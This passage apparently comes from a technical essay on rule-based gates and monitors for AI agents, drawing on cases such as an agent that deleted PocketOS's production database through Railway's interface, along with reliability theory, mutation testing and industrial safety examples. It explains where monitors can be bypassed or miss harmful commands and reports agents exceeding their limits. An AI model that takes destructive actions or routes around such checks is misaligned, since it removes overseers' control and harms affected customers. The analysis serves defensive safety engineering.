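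Someone watching the agent would have had at most nine seconds to notice the request, understand it and intervene, and in practice less, because nothing could be stopped once Railway had accepted the request. A monitor that inspected the database once a minute would have found it already gone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes pre-action denial, which prevents an action, from post-action denial, which lets the action run and withholds only its result from the agent. If the action is irreversible, only pre-action denial enforces the rule. The paper warns that a product offering only post-action denial can still describe its enforcement as switched on.

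The alternative to checking an action first is to make it reversible. Railway delayed deletions made on its dashboard by 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window did not apply. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to its programming interface. Railway (2026) announced that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data with one request. In terms of the Simplex design, the delay makes the recoverable set larger, because a monitor or a person has two days to act instead of nine seconds. Railway says it eventually recovered all of the PocketOS data, but by then PocketOS's customers had already been serving people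 at the counter without their recent bookings.

*Kairos* (2026) proposes a similar delay for an agent's actions more generally, though not for its replies to its own user. Its monitor holds changes to files or data in a staging area and delays messages to outsiders. Meanwhile, the agent continues as though the action had gone through, unless it needs an outsider's answer first. If the monitor blocks the action, it has to notify the agent, which would otherwise keep building on a change that never happened.

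### Watching commands or watching the world

The robot's monitor measures speed and distance and doesn't need to see the robot's commands, while the gate inspects each command before it runs. Winther and Fredriksen distinguish between monitoring an AI's outputs and monitoring the state of the system it controls. Monitoring the state leaves the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment. A monitor that checks outputs discards every output that doesn't satisfy its rules, even when the AI has found a better solution than the people who wrote the rules. But monitoring the state works only if the state changes slowly enough for the monitor to react, and although a robot takes a second to stop, a deletion can give no warning.

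State monitors have another advantage, which is that nobody has to list the dangerous commands in advance. The robot's monitor responds to a shrinking distance whether a bad route, a wrong map or a push from behind caused it. A gate responds only to commands that its rules describe. (What fixed rules can describe is a subject for the next section.)

Designers can combine the two by moving the check to the place where the state changes. In *Kairos*, the monitor sits at the boundary between the agent's isolated environment and everything outside it, and every message in either direction passes through it. A monitor placed where the agent calls its tools checks only the actions the agent declares, and a script the agent has written might do something quite different from its description. A monitor at the boundary would still receive the resulting request, but it would need a rule that recognises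 a raw network request as a deletion, which is harder to write than a rule for a tool called `delete_records`.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate can't determine whether to allow an action, for example because a database doesn't respond to its query or the rules file contains a typo. A fail-closed gate then denies the action, and a fail-open gate permits it. Train signals usually fail closed, switching to "stop" when the system detects a fault.

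Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open. If a gate crashes, their software records the error and lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a simulated airline, where no real passenger loses a flight if a booking is wrongly cancelled. But with a live customer database, a crashed gate would let a deletion go ahead unchecked.

The choice matters particularly when the operator is at fault. Suppose the engineer mistypes a line in the rules and the gate can no longer read them. If the gate fails open, work continues and people may not notice the error until an agent deletes something. If it fails closed, it blocks the next legitimate deletion, and somebody soon finds the error. But failing closed also means that every fault in the gate interrupts work, which gives people a reason to switch it off. A sensible compromise is to fail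 closed for actions that nobody can undo and fail open for harmless ones such as reading a record. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adds that the log should list unchecked actions separately, because counting them as compliant makes the system look more reliable than it is.

A system can also fail open without anyone choosing this. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop message, and the robot keeps driving because it cannot detect that a message is missing. The proposed remedy is for the robot to acknowledge every safety command within a hundredth of a second, with up to three retries if it does not. A stricter design would stop the robot whenever it lost contact.

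### Why the source of a command does not matter

Neither the braking formula nor the gate function depends on who gave the command. The same command in the same state always gets the same answer, whether it came from a model, a tired engineer or an attacker. This is the central argument for using rule-based monitors against operators' mistakes, and Sha makes it explicitly. His first example of a component that nobody can verify is a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. He makes the same point about a sorting program. If a simple check confirms that the result is in order, and a slow but verified program takes over when it isn't, the output will be correct even if a human does the sorting.

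Designers can give up this property by adding a level of authority as an input. In *KAIJU*, the caller sets this level for each task. It is lowest for a routine scheduled job, higher for a human operator, and highest for an explicit override. The model can't raise its own level, which is a reasonable defence against a misbehaving model. The design protects less against an operator's mistake, because the operator can raise the level.

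A monitor could reasonably treat people and models differently. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. If that is right, a command's source is some evidence of whether it is a mistake, and a gate that ignores the source will block more deletions that people want. And ignoring the source helps only if the rule is strict enough to stop a harmful command from anyone. Railway's interface treated the agent exactly like a person, but it accepted any request with a valid token, so it deleted the database at the agent's request.

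A monitor also helps only if every command passes through it, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that no output of a language model can cause a forbidden action if the check is deterministic, contains no language model and covers every command. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) anticipates the objection that such guarantees amount to little more than saying that a monitor that enforces its rules enforces its rules. The hard part is meeting the condition, and the paper describes several ways to do so. The weakest is for programmers to put the monitor at the one point where the agent's software calls its tools, and to be careful never to call a tool directly. A program can search the code for direct calls, though it will miss some. The strongest is to restrict the operating system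 or the network so that the tools can reach nothing except the monitor.

At PocketOS, a network restriction would have forced the agent's request through a gate, which would still have needed a rule against deleting volumes.

A gate on the agent's tool calls stops a mistaken deletion that an engineer asks the agent to carry out, but not one that the engineer makes directly by logging in with a personal password and typing the command. To stop both, the company has to put the gate in front of the database itself, so that it checks people's commands as well as the agent's, and make the database refuse every other connection. The engineer then can't bypass the gate, even when the rule is wrong and the deletion is urgent.

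## Which harmful commands can a fixed rule recognise?

Even a gate that receives every command needs a rule that picks out the harmful ones. A fixed rule can do this when the harm is evident from the command itself, the records or earlier commands, but not when it depends on what somebody meant.

### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a program

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can only intervene by stopping it. The monitor can use the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids some event, so every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does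 afterwards can repair it.

His simplest example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to track only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then stops the program at the first attempt to send a message.

A rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service is not a safety property. The service might still arrive however long the customer has waited, so at no point has the seller definitely broken the rule. The monitor can forbid the seller from doing anything else until it provides the service, but a seller that does nothing would comply with that restriction.

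*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for a set time after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request gets an answer within a set time, because it can detect when a deadline is missed but can't prevent that by stopping the program.

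The distinction matters when supervision lapses. No monitor can make an engineer look at an alarm within ten minutes, but a gate can refuse all the agent's further commands until someone acknowledges the alarm. Acknowledgement then becomes a condition for continuing, like the closed guard on the lathe. The drawback is that work stops whenever nobody is at the desk. Basin and colleagues also put administrative actions, such as granting someone a role, among those that most monitors can observe but not prevent. If the engineer gives the agent wider permissions, the gate can't undo that, but it can refuse the commands that the new permissions would allow.

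### Personal data, a daily cap and revoked access

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to gates on AI agents' tool calls. Ray requires that the gate never interfere with a sequence of actions that complies with the policy, and proves that such a gate can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and information to recognise each violation. If both conditions hold, the gate refuses any action that would complete a violation.

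The paper's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies. One caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and rejects any transfer that would exceed the cap. If the cap is $10,000 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $7,000 that day, the gate allows another $3,000 but rejects $4,000. The gate needs a trusted clock to determine the date. Another policy prohibits the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access. To enforce it, the gate needs to store only a single yes-or-no entry in memory.

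The remaining policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A fixed rule can easily check the recipient against the list, but it can't reliably decide whether the text contains personal data. It might find a phone number by its pattern of digits, but "the teacher on the second floor who had surgery in May" identifies someone without a number or a name. Ray's proof covers this policy only if the gate receives a correct judgement of whether the text contains personal data, and in practice that judgement comes from a source that makes mistakes, such as a learned classifier.

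The company can avoid the question by adopting a stricter rule, for example that the assistant may email only people on the approved list. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. But the stricter rule also blocks harmless actions, and the strictest possible rule blocks every action.

Many ordinary business rules present the same difficulty. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes requirements that a language model drew up for an airline's agent. Most concerned procedure. One, for example, was that the customer had explicitly confirmed after seeing a full summary, and the arguments of a booking call don't show whether that happened. An airline could make the confirmation checkable by having the customer press a button that records it in the database. The gate could then verify that the customer had pressed the button, but not that they had read the summary.

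### The same command with two intentions

Suppose an engineer tells the agent to delete last year's orders from the production database. The company may want this because it has archived them elsewhere, or the engineer may have meant the test database. The tool, the arguments and the contents of the database can be identical in both cases.

Ray built 123 pairs of byte-identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from a user with authority to give it, and the other followed the same instruction in text that a tool had returned. A check that sees only the call can do no better than chance at identifying the unauthorised one. One language model that was also given the source of the instruction rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. Knowing the source doesn't help to detect an operator's mistake, because both of the engineer's deletions come from a user with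 authority to order them.

A rule over that command can only allow both deletions or block both. Let p be the share of such orders that are mistakes, C the loss from a mistaken deletion, and c the cost of a false block, which here means stopping a deletion that the company wanted. Blocking is the cheaper choice if

pC > (1 − p)c

If one deletion order in 50 is a mistake, blocking all of them reduces harm only if a mistaken deletion does more than 49 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block means an hour's wait, losing the only copy of a customer database easily meets that condition, but losing a temporary log file does not.

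### What a rule can check instead of intent

Designers can base a rule on a measurable feature that harmful commands often share, most obviously their size. A rule could let the agent delete at most 100 customer records a day, which might cover routine clean-up and would leave most of a production database intact. However, the limit wouldn't stop a mistake that affects 80 records, and it would block a planned migration of 50,000.

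What a cap counts also matters. A cap on the number of tool calls would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in one call. Ray's cap applies to each recipient, so with a limit of $10,000 the assistant could still send $500,000 in a day to 50 recipients. A cap on the total would prevent that, but it might also stop the monthly payroll.

The company can forbid the agent to take any action that nobody can undo, but this also blocks legitimate actions. Customers may have a legal right to have their data erased, for example, so someone has to keep a way of deleting it, and that route needs its own protection. A milder rule requires a recent backup before any deletion. A gate can enforce this kind of rule because the rule concerns only what has already happened. But at PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the data, so the agent could have complied with a backup rule and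 still deleted everything.

A delay, like Railway's 48-hour window for deletions, gives people time to notice a mistake and lets a monitor enforce more kinds of rules. Ray considers a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but not if it has to release or refuse the payment immediately, because it can't recall the money if the confirmation never comes. A window like Railway's also means that the company keeps data for two days after it meant to erase it, and that urgent work has to wait. If a file of customer records has leaked onto a public website, delaying its deletion causes further harm.

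A gate can also hold a command until a second person approves it. The gate can verify that the two logins differ and that the second has the authority to approve, but not that the second person read the request, or even that the logins belong to two people. An engineer who can grant roles might approve their own request from another account. Each request also takes up a colleague's time, and at night there may be no colleague to ask.

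A fixed rule can recognise more harmful commands if it compares them with an independent record, because the record adds new information. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions contained the policy. The agent refused when a fixed rule checked the payment method on the order record.

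The engineer's company could use the same method by allowing deletions only in databases that another team has put on a retirement list. If the engineer names the wrong database, it will probably not be on the list, so the gate will reject the command. Planned deletions will go through. The gate can distinguish two commands that look the same because the list records what the company wants deleted. But someone has to maintain the list, and an outdated one will block deletions that people need. If the engineer can edit the list, they may make the same mistake there as in the command.

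### When the operator means harm

An employee who wants to do damage can look for a version of a harmful command that the rules allow. Rules about wording are especially weak against this. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, contrasts a list of forbidden words, which software can enforce exactly, with the instruction to prevent hateful speech, which needs a trained model. A writer can get around the list by misspelling a word or expressing the same contempt in polite language. The list will also block a moderator who quotes a forbidden word in a complaint.

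Baracaldo also treats "Remove SSN and names" as a policy that pattern matching can enforce. That is plausible for US social security numbers, which have a fixed format, but too optimistic for names, since some, such as Rose and Mark, are also ordinary words.

Rules about effects are harder to evade. If no command may change more than 100 customer records a day, the limit applies whether the departing engineer has the agent delete the records or overwrite them with blanks. Rules can also cover combinations of actions. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an agent with one tool that queries a database and another that updates a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system allows both tools but blocks the update after the query, because the update could carry customer data out of the company. This rule resembles Schneider's ban on sending after reading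 and can have the same drawback, since a strict version would also block an update that contains no customer data.

A monitor of Schneider's kind cannot exactly enforce the rule that a secret must not influence what outsiders observe. Suppose an agent ends its daily email with "regards" on some days and "best wishes" on others. It might be leaking a secret one bit at a time, but a single email doesn't show whether a different secret would have led to a different ending.

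Some misuse is an ordinary command with a bad purpose. A support worker who may look up any customer's address can look up a former partner's. The company could require an open request from that customer before each lookup, which again checks the command against an independent record. The worker would then have to forge a request or wait for a real one.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. When Ravindran and Deochake's system vetted tools using the fullest evidence, its logical rules rejected two of eight harmless ones. One of the two was a program that runs commands on the user's own computer and has many of the powers that malicious tools use.

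Two of the rules printed by Kamath and colleagues differ from the shop policy they are meant to enforce. The shop requires a gift card used for a refund to be in the customer's own account. The refund rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name without checking whose card it is, though the refund tool may check this itself. The rule for viewing orders is too strict. The shop lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and zip code, but the rule accepts only the email lookup, so it would block someone who had used the other method. A test of compliance with the printed rules would not reveal either problem.

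A rule's terms must also match the real system. Schneider notes that a ban on sending works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be hard to find.

A typing error can produce a rule that no command will ever trigger. Ray proves that no program can detect every such rule if the rule language is powerful enough. A language is powerful enough if it has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A more limited language avoids this problem and can still express caps and revoked access, which is a good reason to keep rule languages simple.

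The most basic test of a rule set checks that each rule fires on at least one test case. Software testers call this coverage, but a monitor's coverage means the share of harmful actions that its rules describe. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage in ordinary software is not strongly correlated with how well the tests find faults, after controlling for the number of tests.

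Mutation testing is a more demanding method in which testers alter the rules, for example by deleting one, and check whether the existing tests detect the change. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 altered versions of ten systems in which several agents share the work. In one system, an agent that answers airline passengers' general questions must not change seat bookings. If that restriction is removed, the system still answers most passengers correctly, so a test that checks only the answers will pass.

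The researchers compared three ordinary sets of tests. The best one scored 72% when the researchers looked for any change in how the agents worked together, but only 56% when they looked for forbidden tool calls. The ordinary sets did worst on alterations that removed a restriction, detecting 19% to 28% of them. In this setup, removing a restriction did not by itself make the tool usable, so the missed changes were not yet dangerous. But an operator who loosens a rule to finish a job makes the same kind of change, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. As an upper bound, the researchers also built a set with a test for every permission, restriction and handover, which caught all the alterations that they counted.

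Tests can miss an altered rule for several reasons. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines 225 alterations to agents' tools that an automatic checker missed. In 119 cases, no clause in the checker's specification covered the alteration. In another 86, a clause covered it, but the tests never put the tool into a state where the fault would show. The other 20 crashed the checker.

An overall pass rate can also hide a missing rule. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) deletes an airline's 24-hour cancellation rule and counts the change as detected only if the agent's overall pass rate falls by more than ten percentage points. If five test cases in 100 involve cancellations, the pass rate can fall by at most five points, so the deletion goes undetected. The paper therefore also scores the relevant cases separately. *Runtime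 Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) pairs each altered rule with a case that should expose the change and the expected reason for rejection, so that a rejection for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a success.

Mutation testing starts from the existing rules, so it can't reveal a missing rule. To find missing rules, someone has to write realistic scenarios without consulting the rule set. Ravindran and Deochake's full rule set handled all 20 test scenarios correctly, but they had designed the scenarios together with the rules. They acknowledge that the result shows only that the program matches its specification, and they call for independently written scenarios. An engineer who wrongly believes that test and production data are separate will write rules that depend on that separation, and probably scenarios that include it. If so, the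 rules will pass every test but fail on the real system.

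## How much protection does independence add?

If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in ten thousand times. The chemical industry developed layers-of-protection analysis from this multiplication in the 1990s. An engineer takes one initiating event and one consequence, estimates how often the event happens, and multiplies that by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer doesn't act when it should.

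Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once in ten years. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten nobody responds soon enough. An emergency shutdown then stops the reaction, except one time in a hundred. The reactor overheats

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the alarm and the shutdown share a thermometer, and that a broken thermometer accounts for half of the shutdown's failures. Each of those failures now silences the alarm too. The reactor overheats about 0.00055 times a year, or once in roughly 1,800 years, although neither layer has become less reliable on its own.

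A protection layer also has to be independent of the initiating event, which is harder to arrange when that event is a person's mistake. A prompt to confirm a mistaken command barely counts as a layer, because it relies on the engineer who made the mistake to catch it.

### Putting the operator into the arithmetic

For a gate in front of the engineer's agent, the number of harmful commands that get through in a year is

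f × [(1 − c) + c × (b + (1 − b) × p)]

Here f is the number of harmful commands a year, c is the gate's coverage (the share of those commands that its rules describe), b is the chance that the operator at fault has also bypassed the gate, and p is the gate's probability of failure on demand. The gate stops a harmful command only if it has a rule for that command, is switched on and works, so the formula simplifies to f × [1 − c(1 − b)(1 − p)].

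The numbers below are illustrative and assume ten harmful commands a year. (Evidence on how often people really bypass monitors comes in a later section.)

| Coverage (c) | Bypass (b) | Failure on demand (p) | Harmful commands that get through each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 5% | 1% | 4.4 |
| 60% | 5% | 0% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5% | 1% | 2.5 |

A gate that fails once in a hundred demands lets through 1% of the harm it is meant to stop. If the operator also bypasses it one time in twenty, about 6% gets through, and if the rules also miss 40% of harmful commands, about 44% does. In that last case, a gate that never failed would reduce the remaining harm by only about 1%, whereas raising the share of harmful commands the rules cover from 60% to 80% would reduce it by over 40%. Failures in the gate's hardware and code may therefore be the smallest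 of the three gaps, even though engineers may be drawn to work on them because they are fairly easy to measure.

b is the share of harmful commands issued while the gate is off. It is easy to underestimate because it can be much larger than the share of time the gate is off. Suppose the engineer turns the gate off for only 1% of the year, but does so for large, rushed migrations, when 20% of the harmful commands happen. The rush is a common cause of the mistakes and the missing gate, so b is 20% rather than 1%. With full coverage, about 2.1 harmful commands a year get through, ten times as many as if the mistakes had been spread evenly.

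The formula weights all harmful commands equally, so the figure of 4.4 understates the benefit of a gate that covers the most destructive 60%. The formula also holds f fixed, but f will rise if engineers check their commands less carefully because a gate is there. With 60% coverage, f would have to rise from ten to about 23 before the company was worse off than with no gate. With full coverage and no bypass, it would have to reach 1,000.

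Suppose the company in the 60% case adds a copy of the gate on a separate server, and the two gates fail on demand independently. The combined chance of failure on demand drops from 1% to 0.01%, but the number of harmful commands that get through falls only from 4.36 to 4.30 a year, because the copy has the same rules and the engineer who switches off one gate switches off both. If another team controls the copy, and bypasses of the two gates are unrelated, the number falls to about 4.02. A second gate with different rules that cover half of the commands the original misses lowers it to about 2.5, even if the same engineer can switch off both gates.

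### Separately written programs that fail together

One way to get a backup monitor with different faults is to have different people write it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program.

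The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's blog post on the data, *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), calculates that unrelated failures would have produced about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

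The students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

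Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize this result. They had tested only one problem, and the programs were fairly short. Most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their courses, although the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They concluded that voting among several programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts, which does not make it useless. Supporters of the technique objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had described it inaccurately.

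Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So a company can't assume that its gate and backup will have different faults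 just because agents from different vendors wrote them.

Ron and colleagues nonetheless argue that their results support the technique. When they combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131. But the 387 average is misleading because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Majority voting easily corrects for one unusually bad program, but it does much less about a mistake that a large minority of the programs share.

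*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the standard explanation for shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs share no code and were written by people who have never met. 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails at random on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates would predict one joint failure in a million inputs. But because both programs fail only on hard inputs, the real rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

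Testing can't easily justify the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify it at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The testing would take too long. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has, absent other information, only about an even chance of running as long again, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. A gate on an agent doesn't need to be as reliable, but it also rarely faces real harmful commands. If it faced ten a year, even a gate that failed one time in ten would have about a 35% chance of stopping them all. A first year without failures is therefore weak evidence, and the company would have to test the gate with a large number of artificial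 commands.

### Does a 60% checker leave only 8% missed?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the same multiplication to defend imperfect AI checkers. It responds to a benchmark whose makers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a checker only has to catch some of the hazards people miss. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI model spots 60%, both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, compared with 20% for the person alone. The checker here is a learned model, but the calculation would be the same for a fixed rule.

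The general point is right, but the figure of 8% doesn't follow from the two accuracies. Out of 100 hazards, the person misses 20 and the model misses 40. The number missed by both could be anywhere from 0, if the model catches all 20 that the person misses, to 20, if it catches none of them. It is 8 only if the model does exactly as well on the hazards that the person misses as on the rest. If those hazards are harder than average, so that the model catches only six of the 20, then both miss 14.

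Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors would be the most dangerous case, and argues that a model in an advisory role makes errors that are largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. That is plausible for fatigue, since a model that reads the same protocol at nine in the morning and nine at night does not tire. It is less plausible for a hazard that nobody has recorded, because neither the person nor the model has the information. The paper does not measure the overlap, so 8% is best read as an illustration. (How far the errors of different AI monitors overlap belongs to a later section.)

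The person might also pay less attention because the checker is there. If the person's detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, the share that both miss is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, even if their errors are unrelated. The person would have missed the same 20% without the checker, so the checker would have added no protection.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it is simple enough that it might contain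 no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Let pA be the chance that the complicated channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The chance that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most

pA × pB

The proof makes the worst-case assumption that if the simple channel has any fault, it fails every time the complicated channel does. The system then fails only if the complicated channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. A hard demand makes the complicated channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't make the simple channel more likely to be imperfect, because the simple channel's design is the same for every demand. This avoids the problem found in the students' programs.

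The proof takes pA and pB as known, whereas in practice people have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two channels may be connected. If the complicated channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood what the system has to do, and that misunderstanding could affect the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a cause that defeats both channels. With assessors' estimates PA and PB, the bound becomes approximately

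C + PA × PB

They suggest 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB as plausible, cautious values, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00002 per demand. Half of that comes from C, the common-cause term. If engineers made both channels ten times better, PA × PB would fall to a hundredth of its value, but the total would still be slightly above 0.00001 because C would not change.

An incident in February 2005 shows what C can contain. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers were responsible for pumping fuel between tanks, and the one in control had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels independently and could generate a low-fuel warning. But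 the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not classify them as failed. The device's independent information didn't help because a mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer "healthy" had disabled both the pumping and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

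The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of a manufacturer removing a simple channel. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In some of these accidents, the operator corrected an entry on the screen so quickly that the software missed part of the change, and the machine fired a powerful beam with its parts in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a related software fault, but its hardware interlocks cut off the beam when the parts were out of place, so the fault blew fuses instead of causing overdoses. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

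This isn't a controlled comparison, since the two machines differed in other ways. The operators had also acted reasonably, because correcting a typing error quickly is normal. But like the switch on the lathe's guard, the older machine's interlocks could stop a harmful sequence that neither the operator nor the programmer had foreseen. The interlocks also hid the fault, since a blown fuse looks like an electrical nuisance, so the older software seemed safer than it was. A company that puts a gate around an agent can avoid this by investigating the actions it blocks instead of only counting them.

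A simple channel also adds false activations. At Sizewell B, either system can shut the reactor down, so either can do it needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this risk is no lower when shutdowns are rarely needed. Suppose the engineer's agent issues 20,000 harmless commands a year and the gate wrongly blocks one in 1,000. The result is 20 false blocks a year, twice the number of harmful commands, and each is a reason to switch the gate off.

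A gate on an AI agent may not count as possibly perfect. To be perfect in this sense, a gate must never allow the critical failure, and following its written rules is not enough. A gate that covers only 60% of harmful commands is certainly imperfect for the other 40%, even if someone has proved that its code follows its rules exactly. A gate with one narrow job, such as preventing the deletion of any volume that holds production data, is a better candidate, provided it covers every route to deletion.

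The proof also depends on the simple channel being the same on every demand. If the engineer can edit the gate's rules, the gate may be perfect on most days but not during a difficult migration, when the engineer is also most likely to name the wrong database. The two failures are then dependent again, so multiplying their probabilities isn't valid. The bound could still hold for the same code and rules if the engineer couldn't change them.

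## What happens when a monitor can overrule a driver or a pilot?

Some monitors in cars, fighter jets and trains act without the operator's approval, and some of their results have been measured. Automatic braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, and a system that pulls F-16s out of dives has saved about a dozen pilots. But in 2018 and 2019, an automatic rule in the Boeing 737 MAX acted on false sensor readings and helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people, even though the pilots were correctly trying to raise the nose.

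### When a car brakes for its driver

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is shrinking. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision. If that time gets too short, the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond soon enough, the car brakes.

Automatic braking can interfere with a driver who was planning to swerve. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. Swerving 2 m to the side at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, and the car covers 18 m in that time. Between 25 m and 18 m from the stationary car, the driver can still avoid the crash by swerving but not by braking, so a system that brakes at 25 m will sometimes interrupt someone who was about to change lanes. If it waits until 18 m, it can only make the crash less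 severe. At 10 m/s this conflict doesn't arise, because the car can stop in about 6 m but needs 9 m to swerve. A driver who hasn't acted by 7 m can avoid the crash only by braking.

The braking rule is fixed, but its inputs often come from a trained model. Radar measures distance and speed directly, whereas a camera supplies only an image, and carmakers generally use a trained model to find the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in it. A system that relies on such a model is only partly rule-based, because the model determines whether there is anything to brake for.

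The largest studies of these brakes come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) run by the non-profit MITRE. The 2025 PARTS study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, links factory records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 US states. The table gives each system's estimated reduction in the type of crash it addresses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

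| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
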